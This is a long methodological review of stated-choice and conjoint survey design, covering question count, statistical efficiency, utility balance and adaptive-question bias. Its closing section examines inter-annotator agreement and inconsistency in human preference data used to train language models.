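Li and colleagues next tested whether later answers make predictions worse, using two existing data sets on choices between sooner and later sums of money. Participants had each answered 20 questions from DEEP Time, a procedure that picks each question based on the person's earlier answers. Li and colleagues used these answers to estimate each person's long-run discounting, which is how quickly a sum loses value as the wait for it grows, and present bias, which is the extra value a sum loses merely because it isn't available today.

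They estimated both quantities after each of the 20 questions and used each estimate to predict three outside measures: 12 further choices between sums of money, an index of 26 self-reported behaviours (such as smoking, flossing and saving), and the person's credit score from a credit bureau. The first two measures covered 1,308 people, and the credit scores covered 417.

Li and colleagues reported a peak only where the prediction was significantly better than both the average for all shorter questionnaires and the average for all longer ones. They reported a plateau where the prediction was better than for the shorter questionnaires but did not change significantly afterwards.

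| Outside measure | Long-run discounting | Present bias |
|---|---|---|
| 12 further money choices | Peak after 9 questions | Peak after 7 questions |
| Self-reported behaviours | Plateau from 6 questions | No significant change |
| Credit score | Plateau from 7 questions | Plateau from 10 questions |

Both peaks concern another questionnaire. The article's abstract also claims reduced validity for real-world behaviours, but Li and colleagues' supplementary tables don't support that. Long-run discounting predicted the self-reported behaviours with as little error after 20 questions as after nine or 13. Its error in predicting credit scores did increase after the 11th question, but not significantly (p = 0.12). A plateau is still useful to know about, because it means the last ten or so questions took up people's time without measurably improving the forecast.

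The peaks are also small. On the transformed scale that Li and colleagues used for errors, the error in predicting the further money choices from long-run discounting rose from 0.702 after nine questions to 0.728 after 20. For present bias, it rose from 0.722 after seven questions to 0.753. Both increases are about 4%. Oddly, the estimate of long-run discounting predicted those choices no better after 20 questions than after one, which casts doubt on how much this measure of error can detect. However, the results for the further money choices held separately among Mechanical Turk workers and members of a market research panel, which supports the finding.

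Adaptation is only one possible cause of these peaks. Participants answered the 12 money questions before they started DEEP Time, so their early DEEP answers were closest in time to the choices that Li and colleagues were predicting. Any drift in how people answered would make the early answers look more predictive, as in Ekstromer's comparison with task 5.

DEEP Time also tends to offer options that are closer and closer in value, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that people may answer these harder questions less accurately. Difficulty alone shouldn't make a forecast worse, because a choice model already allows for uncertain answers when options are close. But if the hard questions confuse people more than the model assumes, it will give those answers too much weight.

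### Twenty laptops and one more

Li and colleagues used a conjoint study with fixed questions to avoid this problem. They reanalysed eye-tracking data from 70 people who each made 20 choices among four Dell laptops with six attributes. Participants also made one separate choice among six laptops, either before or after the other 20. One participant, drawn at random, received a laptop they had chosen. The prize had a 50% chance of coming from the separate choice and a 2.5% chance of coming from each of the others, which gave participants a reason to take every choice seriously, especially the separate one.

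Participants looked at 77% of the information on the screen for the first question and 61% for the last. Their attention also became less even. Li and colleagues measured this with an index that is 0 when a person looks at every attribute equally and 2.45 when they compare all four laptops on one attribute and ignore the rest. The fitted trend rises from about 0.39 to 0.55, so most people were still looking at several attributes at the end.

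Li and colleagues then estimated each person's part-worths from the first two questions, the first three, and so on, and calculated the probability each resulting model gave to the laptop the person picked in the separate choice. They call the average of these probabilities the hit rate. Guessing among the six laptops would give 17%. The hit rate peaked at 69%, using the first six questions, when the separate choice came last, and at 56%, using the first three, when it came first.

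The two groups had about 35 people each, and their results conflict on the best length. Li and colleagues report that when the separate choice came last, six questions beat the average of all shorter questionnaires by 31.0 points and the average of all longer ones by 15.6. When it came first, six questions did worse than both averages, by 8.2 and 7.0 points, though neither difference is significant at the 5% level. Results in that group peaked at three questions, but there is little evidence of a rise before the peak, because the only shorter questionnaire had two questions.

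Even where the evidence for a peak at six questions is strongest, the hit rate fell afterwards and then recovered somewhat towards the end. The estimate from 14 questions did 7.8 points worse than the average of the estimates from 15 to 20. In a model that compares each length directly with the full 20 questions, six questions did 11.6 points better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.083). With so few people, a few unusual choices could account for much of this pattern.

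All participants saw the 20 questions in the same order, so the effects of position and content can't be separated. If the first six questions happened to test the same trade-offs as the separate choice, they would predict it well even if nobody adapted. Similarly, the estimates favoured larger screens until about the eighth question, after which the advantage disappeared. People may have stopped caring about screen size, or the later questions may have combined large screens with other features in a way that changed the estimates.

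Li and colleagues also found that the weight people gave to different attributes became more uneven as they added questions, which they take as a sign of more selective choosing. Some of the increase could come from the estimation method. With few answers per person, the model pulls everyone's part-worths towards the group average. With more answers, the estimates can differ more between people, so someone who cared mostly about price all along would look more single-minded after 20 questions than after three.

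The eye-tracking data explain little of the decline. In Li and colleagues' analysis, changes in how evenly people looked at the attributes accounted for about 1 point of the 11.6-point difference in hit rate between six questions and 20. The link between uneven attention and a lower hit rate was uncertain (p = 0.059). Some of the remaining difference could be noise, because the hit rate is a predicted probability and falls when the estimated scale falls, even if the model still ranks the chosen laptop first.

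Li and colleagues recommend that researchers look for such peaks in their own data and drop the questions that come after them. But the best of 19 questionnaire lengths will look good partly by luck, so a researcher who picks a length this way should check it on new respondents. A firmer test of the idea would also give each person a different question order and predict actual purchases, since the separate laptop choice was still made from a table of attributes on a screen.

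### Better-informed shoppers

Johnson and Orme interpret the change in priorities more favourably. People often use brand as a stand-in for qualities they haven't examined, such as reliability. As respondents gain experience, they may learn to examine those qualities directly and to notice price, becoming "better shoppers". On this view, later answers are more considered than earlier ones.

*Learning affects top down and bottom up modulation of eye movements* describes three robust findings about repeated decisions: people get faster, use less information and become more accurate. The article concludes that people must be getting better at deciding. But one of the studies it cites for the improvement, the transport research by Hess and colleagues, measured consistency, which a fixed shortcut can also produce.

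People who look at less information may still make similar choices. *Using eye tracking to understand decision making in conjoint experiments* reports that as tables grew more complex, people concentrated on the attributes that mattered to them and ignored less relevant ones, while their choices stayed fairly stable. The study varied the number of attributes and options, not the position of a task in a long series, but it does show that a fall from 77% to 61% of information viewed could leave people's choices largely intact.

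Whether early or later answers are more valid therefore depends on the decision the analyst wants to forecast. Johnson and Orme suggest that first answers may be best for impulse purchases, while later ones seem closer to carefully researched purchases. Li and colleagues point out that even a careful buyer is unlikely to behave like a practised respondent. A car buyer may compare only a few models and rarely buys another car soon afterwards, so they have little chance to develop a routine.

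The laptop study offers a small test of the two views. Participants who made the separate choice last had already compared laptops 20 times, yet their first six answers alone predicted that choice best. If practice had taught them what they really wanted, their later answers should have helped to predict it. Closeness in time can't explain the result, because the later answers were closer to the separate choice. Li and colleagues suggest that the change to six options and the higher stakes led people to abandon their shortcuts. The result counts against the "better shoppers" view, but it rests on one choice by each of about 35 people.

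### Stable averages and unstable individuals

The early peak in validity that Li and colleagues found can be reconciled with *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments*, which found only limited increases in satisficing over as many as 30 tasks. Li and colleagues tried to predict what each individual would do, while the 30-task experiments measured the average effect of an attribute on everyone's choices.

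Suppose all respondents begin by giving a candidate's party and education equal weight, but later half decide mainly by party and the other half mainly by education. The average effect of each attribute may hardly change, since the two groups offset each other. But a model based on the later answers would exaggerate how much each person cares about one attribute and make worse predictions about choices in which they still weigh both.

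People may also adapt almost immediately. The effects of party and education stay steady after the first of the 30 tasks, as they would if respondents settled on a method at once and kept to it. In that case, the stability would not be evidence that the method matches their behaviour elsewhere. Immediate adaptation can't explain a peak at six questions, though, because Li and colleagues' model produces no peak when adaptation is faster than the gain in precision. Both findings can be correct only if some individuals keep changing after the second task in ways that cancel out across the sample.

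Group averages can also change during a survey, as the falling weight of brand relative to price shows. A four-task survey and a twenty-task survey could therefore give a company different estimates of how a whole market will respond to a price increase, even if both are highly reliable.

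## Why statistically efficient questions can be hard to answer

A questionnaire can be shorter if each answer gives the analyst more information. Market researchers have statistical methods for finding informative questions, but these questions often take more thought, because the options differ on many attributes at once and neither is clearly better. The calculations usually treat the amount of random error in people's answers as the same for every question. If harder questions make people answer less consistently, part of the calculated gain in information is lost.

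### How designers compare sets of questions

A survey leaves a range of plausible values for each part-worth. The plausible combinations form an ellipse for two part-worths and an ellipsoid for more. Designers measure the size of this region with the D-error, and they call a design D-efficient if its D-error is low. The D-error is the determinant of the estimates' covariance matrix, raised to the power 1/K for K unknown values. It is inversely proportional to the number of respondents, so a design with half the D-error improves precision as much as doubling the sample.

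Bliemer and Rose point out that, for a logit model, the analyst can calculate the D-error before anyone answers, because it depends only on the attribute levels and the probability of each choice. Those probabilities depend on the part-worths, so the analyst has to guess them first. The traditional guess is zero for all part-worths, which makes every option equally attractive. Even then, there are too many designs to check, about 147 quadrillion ways to pick six tasks in order from the 729 laptop pairings, so software looks for a good design without proving that it is the best.

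Guessing zero favours extreme levels. In the most efficient nine-task laptop design that Bliemer and Rose found under this guess, the prices differ by the full $600 in eight tasks. Suppose a pilot study then finds that saving $600 is worth 2.4 to respondents, while the best processor is worth only 0.5 more than the worst, and the largest disk 0.83 more than the smallest. Price would decide the choice in most of the tasks, and the analyst would learn little about disks. Using these pilot values as their guess, Bliemer and Rose get a design with a $600 gap in only one task. Under the pilot values, respondents would choose the more attractive laptop 84% of the time on average in the first design and 68% in the second.

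Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, showed that realistic guesses about respondents' preferences lead to more efficient designs, in which the options have more similar chances of being chosen. This design rule, utility balance, makes the options in a choice task about equally attractive. It joined three existing rules: showing each level of an attribute equally often, varying the attributes independently, and avoiding giving two options in a task the same level.

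Huber and Zwerina applied the new rule to five existing designs by swapping or relabelling attribute levels. They calculated that this reduced the number of respondents needed for a given precision by 10–50%, and that much of the reduction remained even when the guesses were badly wrong. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, describe one improved design that balanced 11 of 15 pairs, where the original had balanced none. It was 33% more efficient, so 75 respondents would give the same precision as 100 had before. These reductions depend on people answering balanced pairs as consistently as other pairs.

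### How much one answer reveals

A case with a single unknown weight shows why designers should not aim for perfect balance. Suppose that two options differ by x on one attribute, and that the respondent's weight on that attribute, β, has a true value of 1. With the scale set to 1, the logit formula gives the probability of choosing the better option as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−βx))

Let y be 1 if the respondent chooses the better option and 0 otherwise. The logarithm of the probability of the observed answer changes with β at the rate x(y − p). The variance of this rate is the Fisher information, which measures how well an answer separates nearby values of β. Because y has a variance of p(1 − p),

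information = x²p(1 − p)

After n such questions, the standard error of the estimated weight is about 1/√(n · x²p(1 − p)).

The term p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, so for a fixed x, evenly balanced options give the most information. A designer could balance them by adding something of known value, such as cash, to the weaker option. But balancing them by shrinking x also shrinks x², and at x = 0 the options are identical and the answer provides no information. When x can vary, information peaks where x(2p − 1) = 2, at an x of about 2.4, and the respondent then picks the better option about 92% of the time.

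| Difference x | Chance of picking the better option | Information per answer | Answers needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 | about 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | about 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | about 230 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 | about 350 |

The closest pair in the table is therefore the least informative, even though it is probably the hardest to answer. The best x also depends on the weight the analyst is trying to find. A question with x = 2.4 provides only 42% of the best question's information if the true weight is 2 instead of 1, and 58% if it is 0.5.

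When options have several attributes, a designer can make them differ widely on most attributes and use another to control how close they are in overall appeal. Kanninen (2002), in *Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments*, derived D-optimal designs that use one attribute for this purpose. For example, a designer could pair the largest disk with the smallest and adjust the prices until the choice is fairly close. The options then differ greatly in disk size, but neither is the obvious choice.

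The most efficient questions come closer to an even split between the options as the number of attributes grows. Suppose that all but one of a design's K attributes take extreme levels, in patterns independent of each other, and the last sets the overall difference in value, u. Let p be the probability that the better option is chosen. If u is also independent of the other attributes, the D-error is lowest where u²[p(1 − p)]^K is highest, which happens when u(2p − 1) = 2/K. The better option should then be chosen 82% of the time with two attributes, 77% with three and 74% with four.

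### Whether difficult questions make answers noisier

These calculations assume that every question has the same scale. If the scale is s, the information about β becomes s²x²p(1 − p), provided that the analyst knows s. For a balanced pair, halving the scale cuts the information to a quarter. A 33% gain in efficiency would disappear if the more efficient questions lowered the scale by 13%.

Difficult questions could lead people to make either more errors or fewer. Hauser and Toubia cite Shugan's theory that the effort of making a decision is inversely proportional to the square of the difference in value between the options. Halving the difference would therefore quadruple the effort, which gives people a reason to take shortcuts. But they also cite Haaijer and others, who suggest that people spend more time on balanced choices and so make fewer errors.

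Researchers can test this by letting the scale depend on features of the task. Chung, Boyer and Han (2011), in *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal*, let it depend on the number of options and the number of tasks. Much of the evidence concerns how much information the respondent has to read. DeShazo and Fermo (2002), in *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods*, found that noise increased on average with the number of attributes, and that it first fell and then rose as the number of options grew.

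Bliemer and Rose review several similar experiments. Caussade and others varied the design while keeping the subject of the choice the same. The number of attributes had the largest effect on noise, followed by the number of options and the range of the attribute levels. The number of tasks had the smallest effect, so in that experiment the content of each question mattered more than the length of the questionnaire. Four options worked better than three or five. Arentze and others found no difference in noise between two and three options, but five attributes produced more noise than three and changed the part-worths.

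Political scientists found smaller effects. In *Beyond the breaking point*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019) asked people on Mechanical Turk and in SSI's survey panel to choose between hypothetical US Senate candidates or hotel rooms. They randomly varied how many filler attributes each respondent saw, using fillers that people in an earlier stage had considered unrelated to the attribute of interest. Otherwise, respondents might have inferred that attribute from a filler, which would have changed the attribute's measured effect even if they read everything carefully. The main effects were generally stable, and large numbers of attributes increased satisficing only modestly. This is compatible with the transport results, because a statistically significant increase in noise can be too small to change average effects much.

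In *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments*, Louviere, Islam and colleagues (2008) tested efficiency more directly with 44 experiments in two product categories, varying the number of attributes and the differences between attribute levels. Respondents became less consistent as the design's statistical efficiency increased, regardless of the number of attributes. The relationship remained significant when the model allowed preferences to differ between respondents, so those differences are unlikely to explain all of it.

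Because the experiments varied the differences between levels, people answering the more efficient designs probably had to weigh larger or more numerous differences. The results therefore bear more directly on the rule against overlap than on utility balance. An efficient design is still better than an inefficient one if the information it gains in theory exceeds what it loses because people answer less consistently, and whether it does will vary from study to study.

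A question's difficulty also depends on more than its number of attributes. Choosing between two laptops described by six attributes can be easy if one is better on five of them. *Designs for Stated Preference Experiments* explores entropy as a criterion for choosing designs, alongside efficiency. Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is. For two options, it is 1 bit when each has a 50% chance of being chosen and about 0.4 bits when the chances are 92% and 8%. By this measure, a perfectly balanced question is always the most complex.

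However, entropy comes from the analyst's model, and people may find a question hard for reasons the model leaves out. *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks* instead uses respondents' own ratings of how difficult each choice was. These ratings can show whether a supposedly complex question felt difficult, but people may rate a question as easy because they used a shortcut.

### When earlier answers determine the next question

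Utility balance can also cause bias when software applies it separately to each respondent. Sawtooth Software's adaptive conjoint analysis uses a person's previous answers to find pairs that seem nearly equal in value to them, then asks them to rate how strongly they prefer one option. Hauser and Toubia show that this procedure biases the part-worths even if every answer is right on average.

Suppose someone values a laptop bag's handle at 30 and its logo at 20. The first question asks how much more they value the handle. The true answer is 10, but their answer is equally likely to be 20 too high or 20 too low. If they answer 30, the logo looks less valuable, so the next question measures it directly. Assume for simplicity that this second answer is correct. The analyst then estimates 20 for the logo and 20 + 30 = 50 for the handle. If they answer −10 instead, the handle looks less valuable,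 so the next question measures that. The analyst then estimates 30 for the handle and 40 for the logo.

The average estimate is 40 instead of 30 for the handle and 30 instead of 20 for the logo. Both are too high by 10, which is a larger percentage error for the logo. Hauser and Toubia prove that this happens in general with two features. They compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, in which the winner tends to be someone who overestimated the prize. Here, the pair that looks most balanced is often one whose balance the analyst has overestimated.

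To see how much this matters, they simulated 1,000 identical respondents who each answered 20 adaptive questions about nine features and price. The procedure overestimated the largest part-worth by 12% and the two smallest by 18%. Price had the second-smallest part-worth, and overestimating it made respondents look less willing to pay for most features. A feature worth $150 was estimated at $142, so a company would wrongly reject it if it cost $145 to make.

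In another simulation, the bias grew over roughly the first 20 questions and then levelled off, so part-worths appeared to change even though the simulated respondents never did. A researcher looking for adaptation in this kind of questionnaire could mistake the bias for a real effect. When Hauser and Toubia kept the same questions but drew new errors for the answers, the bias was no longer significant. This supports their explanation that errors in earlier answers cause the bias by influencing which questions respondents see.

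Utility balance also makes ratings less informative. If every pair is perfectly balanced, the correct answer is always "no difference", and someone who cares twice as much about every feature would give the same answers. The analyst could learn how the features compare but not how much any of them matters. In Hauser and Toubia's simulations, adaptive questions were 26.5% less efficient than a fixed design.

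Hauser and Toubia reanalysed a study of laptop bags that had randomly assigned 80 people to adaptive questions and 88 to fixed ones. The estimated error in people's answers was 16% larger with the adaptive questions, a significant difference. This is some of the clearest evidence that close comparisons can make answers noisier, though people in the study rated how strongly they preferred one option to another, and the result may not apply to simple choices.

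Adaptive choice questions did better. Hauser and Toubia tested a method, related to volume removal in robotics, that picks choice questions to narrow the range of possible part-worths quickly. It showed no significant relative bias compared with fixed questions and was 3% more efficient. They tested only one such method, so other adaptive procedures need separate testing.

*Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* disputes how serious the bias is. It argues that an analyst who follows the likelihood principle, as Bayesian methods do, can ignore how earlier answers influenced the choice of questions, because all the relevant evidence about the part-worths is in the probability of the answers actually given. The two sides disagree partly because Hauser and Toubia average the estimates over many imaginary surveys of people with the same part-worths, while a Bayesian analyst asks which part-worths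 are plausible given one set of answers.

The Bayesian argument also requires the analyst to include all the answers that helped select the questions. Adaptive conjoint analysis begins by asking people directly how important each feature is, then uses these ratings to choose the pairs they compare. An analyst who discards the ratings and keeps only the answers about the pairs may therefore still have a problem.

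### Questions with an obvious winner

Questions can also be too easy. The one-weight calculation is useful only when people have something to trade off, and they don't when one option is dominant, meaning at least as good as every other option on every attribute. If two laptops differ only in price, for example, the cheaper one is dominant. With a $600 gap worth 2.4, the logit model predicts that 92% of people will choose the cheaper laptop, which makes this the most informative question in the calculation. In practice nearly everyone would choose it because they have no reason to pay more for the same thing, so their answers would not reveal how much $600 matters to them.

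Obvious winners, or dominant options, are common in designs that nobody has checked for them. Bliemer, Rose and Chorus (2017), in *Detecting dominance in stated choice data and accounting for dominance-based scale differences*, counted them for designs of different sizes, assuming the analyst knows which levels people prefer. With two options and three attributes at three levels each, as in the laptop example, 56% of all possible tasks have a dominant option. The share rises to 89% with three options and falls to 38% with two options and four attributes. Even a nine-task laptop design that is optimal under the usual orthogonal rules contains two such tasks. Utility balance makes dominant options less likely but does not always prevent them.

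Tasks with a dominant option can waste a question and distort the estimates. People choose the dominant option more consistently than the logit model predicts, so the analyst may overestimate the scale. In the Dutch rail survey, the estimated scale was much higher for the obvious first pair than for the later ones. Bliemer and colleagues found in simulated and real data that dominant options can bias estimates and mainly affect scale.

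One way to detect a task with an obvious winner is to measure regret, meaning what a person gives up on the attributes where another option is better. If choosing one option involves no regret, that option is the obvious winner. A designer can reject such a task. An analyst with existing data can keep it and let the model's scale depend on the lowest regret among the options.

Some researchers include such tasks on purpose, as trap questions. A Danish survey about travel time used one as the sixth of nine questions and discarded all the answers of anyone who got it wrong. Bliemer and colleagues suggest that a trap question can backfire if it makes respondents stop taking the survey seriously, so the end of the series may be a better place for it.

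### Ways to make choice tasks easier

One remedy is to let attributes overlap, so that both options have the same level of some attributes and the respondent has fewer differences to compare. An attribute provides no information in a task where it overlaps, which is why strict efficiency rules avoid it. But Bliemer and Rose explain that avoiding overlap can cause problems. If every task pairs an Apple laptop with a Dell, someone who insists on one operating system will choose by brand every time, and their answers won't show how they value price or storage. Some tasks with two Apple laptops would make this person consider the other attributes.

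Bliemer and Rose's designs give a rough idea of how much overlap reduces precision. One nine-task laptop design that has three overlaps and shows each level equally often has a D-error of 0.0272, compared with 0.0225 for a design with neither feature. The first would therefore need about 21% more respondents for the same precision, assuming that all part-worths are zero and people answer both designs equally consistently. Some of this increase comes from showing each level equally often.

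Partial profiles go further by showing only some of the attributes in each task and varying which ones appear. Mühlbacher, Sadler and Jordan (2022), in *Population preferences for non-pharmaceutical interventions to control the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*, used them in a German survey about lockdowns. Each task offered three scenarios and showed four of nine attributes, such as excess deaths, loss of income and curfews, so respondents had 12 facts to compare per task instead of 27. They answered 12 tasks after a warm-up question with an obvious winner, and each attribute appeared in about five of those tasks on average.

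Mühlbacher and colleagues excluded 461 of the 3,467 people who finished the survey, including everyone who took less than six minutes. Since all respondents saw partial profiles, the study cannot show whether more people would have rushed or taken shortcuts with all nine attributes on the screen.

A partial profile captures less information per task, so researchers need more tasks or more people. If they add tasks, each question is easier but the session is longer. Researchers can also simplify the questions by dropping attributes from the study altogether, but *Effects of Stated Choice Design Dimensions on Model Estimates* (2010) notes the argument that very simple designs may leave out things that matter to the decision.

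Blocking, which divides a large set of tasks among respondents, shortens the session without making any question easier. It also increases the number of people the study needs. Bliemer and Rose give a formula for the smallest sample that would make each part-worth statistically significant, and the analyst must multiply the result by the number of blocks. If the formula calls for 50 people to answer all 24 tasks, a study with four blocks of six tasks needs 200. The total number of answers stays at 1,200, but the analyst learns less about each person's preferences.

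## What disagreement among AI annotators says about their effort

Developers can't see how carefully an annotator read a pair of outputs, so they often judge the work by agreement, which is how often people comparing the same outputs make the same choice. In several well-known projects, two annotators agreed on nearly three-quarters of pairs, compared with the half expected if both clicked at random. Carelessness could explain the disagreements, but careful annotators disagree too, and the agreement rate alone doesn't show which disagreements come from carelessness.

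### How often annotators agree

Annotators in OpenAI's early experiments had low agreement. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), they chose the best of four outputs, so two annotators clicking at random would agree 25% of the time. Two annotators agreed 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts.

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's researchers managed the annotators more closely. They gave new annotators feedback on practice comparisons, kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and answered questions in a shared chat room. Annotators now compared two summaries at a time, and they agreed with each other on 72% of the pairs in the training data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports almost the same agreement (72.6%) among the annotators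 for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model trained to follow written instructions. OpenAI had selected these annotators partly because they agreed with its researchers, so an unselected group might have agreed with each other less.

Agreement rates from 2025 and 2026 vary widely with the task. Annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 response pairs in *TaP* (2025), but on 56% of pairs in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), where they judged which of two arguments was more persuasive.

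Many researchers correct these figures for chance. Cohen's kappa and similar measures are 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. With two equally common answers, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus 1, so 56% becomes 0.12, 72.6% becomes 0.45 and 80% becomes 0.60. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), raters who compared 400 pairs of dementia-care dialogues reached 0.52. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.39 for HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia data set than HelpSteer3, and 0.27 for MultiPref, a data set of comparisons between chatbot responses. Its version of kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones, so these two figures are not strictly comparable with the others.

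### Why low agreement need not mean low effort

*How Humans Help LLMs* offers a simple model of carelessness. An annotator reads a pair properly with probability η and flips a coin otherwise. If a careful reader would prefer the first response with probability p, the annotator picks it with probability

q = ½ + η(p − ½)

Two annotators with the same η and p then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)².

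If two careful annotators (η = 1) compare nearly tied responses, and each prefers the first with probability p = 0.6, they agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Now suppose two careless annotators read only one pair in five (η = 0.2) and guess at random on the rest. On a pair so easy that every careful reader would prefer the first response (p = 1), each picks it with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so they also agree 52% of the time.

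The InstructGPT figure is just as ambiguous. Annotators would agree on 72.6% of pairs if every pair had an obvious winner and each annotator guessed on a third of the pairs. They would agree equally often if they never guessed but each had an 84% chance of preferring the better response in every pair.

Close pairs seem to account for part of the disagreement. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that its researchers agreed with each other on about 80% of the easiest pairs, which compared a model's summary with a human-written one, and on about 65% of the hardest, in which both summaries came from the same model. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), four people judged 100 pairs of grammar corrections that three language models had already compared. The people agreed with each other more on the 50 pairs where the models had been unanimous than on the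 50 where the models had split two to one.

OpenAI's researchers presumably wanted good data, so they are a useful comparison for the paid annotators. On one set of summaries, the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (plus or minus 4 points) and with the paid annotators 77% of the time (plus or minus 2). Annotators who match the researchers about as often as the researchers match each other are unlikely to be clicking at random. The researchers agreed about 95% of the time on cases they had discussed. They may have pointed out details that a colleague had missed or agreed on what makes a summary good, though some may have just given in.

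The people who agreed on 56% of the arguments in *STATe-of-Thoughts* had all passed two attention checks. Passing doesn't prove that they read every argument, but they may also have disagreed because people differ in what they find persuasive. Careful reading also can't make up for missing knowledge. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one response to a number theory question recommends the wrong algorithm. An annotator who doesn't know the mathematics could read both responses closely and still have to guess.

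### Sorting disagreements by cause

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) divides the causes of disagreement into the data (such as ambiguous text), the task (such as unclear instructions) and the annotators (such as their background, tastes and mistakes). It also separates systematic variation, which a model could learn to predict, from random variation.

Zhang and colleagues tried to find out how common different causes of disagreement are in two data sets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues called a pair divergent if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divergent. They listed causes after reading 100 divergent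 pairs from each data set, and then three of them classified 50 more from each to see whether they agreed with each other. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Matters of taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |
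| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Whether the model can do the task | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' errors. But their category for mistakes covers mistakes in the responses, and they have no category for annotators who didn't read the responses. If two people clicked at random on a pair with one long and one short response, a researcher looking at the pair would still find a difference in length to explain their disagreement. The percentages would be more informative alongside those for pairs on which annotators agreed, since those responses probably often differ in length too.

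In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, different annotators significantly preferred opposite responses. An annotator who finds two responses nearly equal has little reason to grade one as much better, so these disagreements suggest conflicting standards or careless grading rather than close calls.

### Asking the same person again

A researcher can remove differences between people by asking one person the same question twice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. They were highly consistent with their own earlier ratings but agreed much less with each other. Krippendorff's alpha (another measure that corrects for chance) between annotators was 0.61 for similarity of form, 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.33 for similarity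 of meaning. People who click at random can't repeat their own ratings reliably, so most of this disagreement probably comes from lasting differences in how people judge similarity.

Preferences may be less stable than judgements of similarity, judging by the 68% repeat rate in the small test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

Repeated questions are also poor at revealing shortcuts, since an annotator who always picks the longer response will repeat nearly every choice.

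### Ratings without a settled preference behind them

People may also answer inconsistently because they have no stable view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this is a widespread problem in RLHF data. They borrow the term "non-attitude" from public opinion research, where it means an answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter. In 1964, Converse found that people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, often gave essentially random answers. A constructed preference, by contrast, is one a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so it can change with the wording.

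People rated chatbot responses in the PRISM data set and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms, both on 100-point scales. Ghafouri and colleagues searched each data set for pairs of similar items that the same annotator had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

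Both counts include differences that a careful annotator could have good reasons for. Of the 136 PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. The 673 PluriHarms pairs came from 100 annotators who rated the same seven pairs of prompts. In four of those seven, Ghafouri and colleagues considered one prompt more harmful than the other. In about 106 of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent, the annotator had rated that prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected. Under a stricter count in the same paper, the rate of strong inconsistency in PluriHarms is 12%.

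Some inconsistent ratings are hard to explain as considered judgements. One PRISM annotator gave the same standard reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone gave the same response from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement failures, such as misreading, and one as a real but unsettled opinion.

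These proportions describe only cases selected for being inconsistent, so they can't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. Carelessness could also produce many of these inconsistencies, since a person who picks numbers at random might easily give a greeting 10 one day and 100 the next. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, but someone who passes a few checks can still have lapses elsewhere.

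Three of the seven PluriHarms pairs seemed to make the same request in different words, so they could be used to test the effect of wording. Annotators rated the two versions more than 30 points apart in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and annotators on average rated the first reactor prompt 15 points more harmful than the second. They may have noticed a difference that the researcher considered unimportant.

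### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined what happens to harm labels if a developer leaves out inconsistent annotators. PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so they measured consistency indirectly. They grouped the prompts by type of harm, such as self-harm or invasion of privacy, and calculated the variance of each annotator's ratings in every group where that person had rated at least five prompts. They then divided this variance by the average variance of random samples of the same size drawn from all the person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary about as much within one type of harm as across all types.

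They simulated panels of five annotators and used a rating of 50 as the threshold for calling a prompt harmful. They report that filtering out high-inconsistency annotators flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. In their detailed results, they list 17 flipped prompts for panels drawn from the more consistent half of annotators and 11 for those drawn from the less consistent half, but they don't show how these counts produce the 18.6%. Panels of five can easily change their verdict on a close case, so it would help to know how many labels flip after removing a random half of the annotators.

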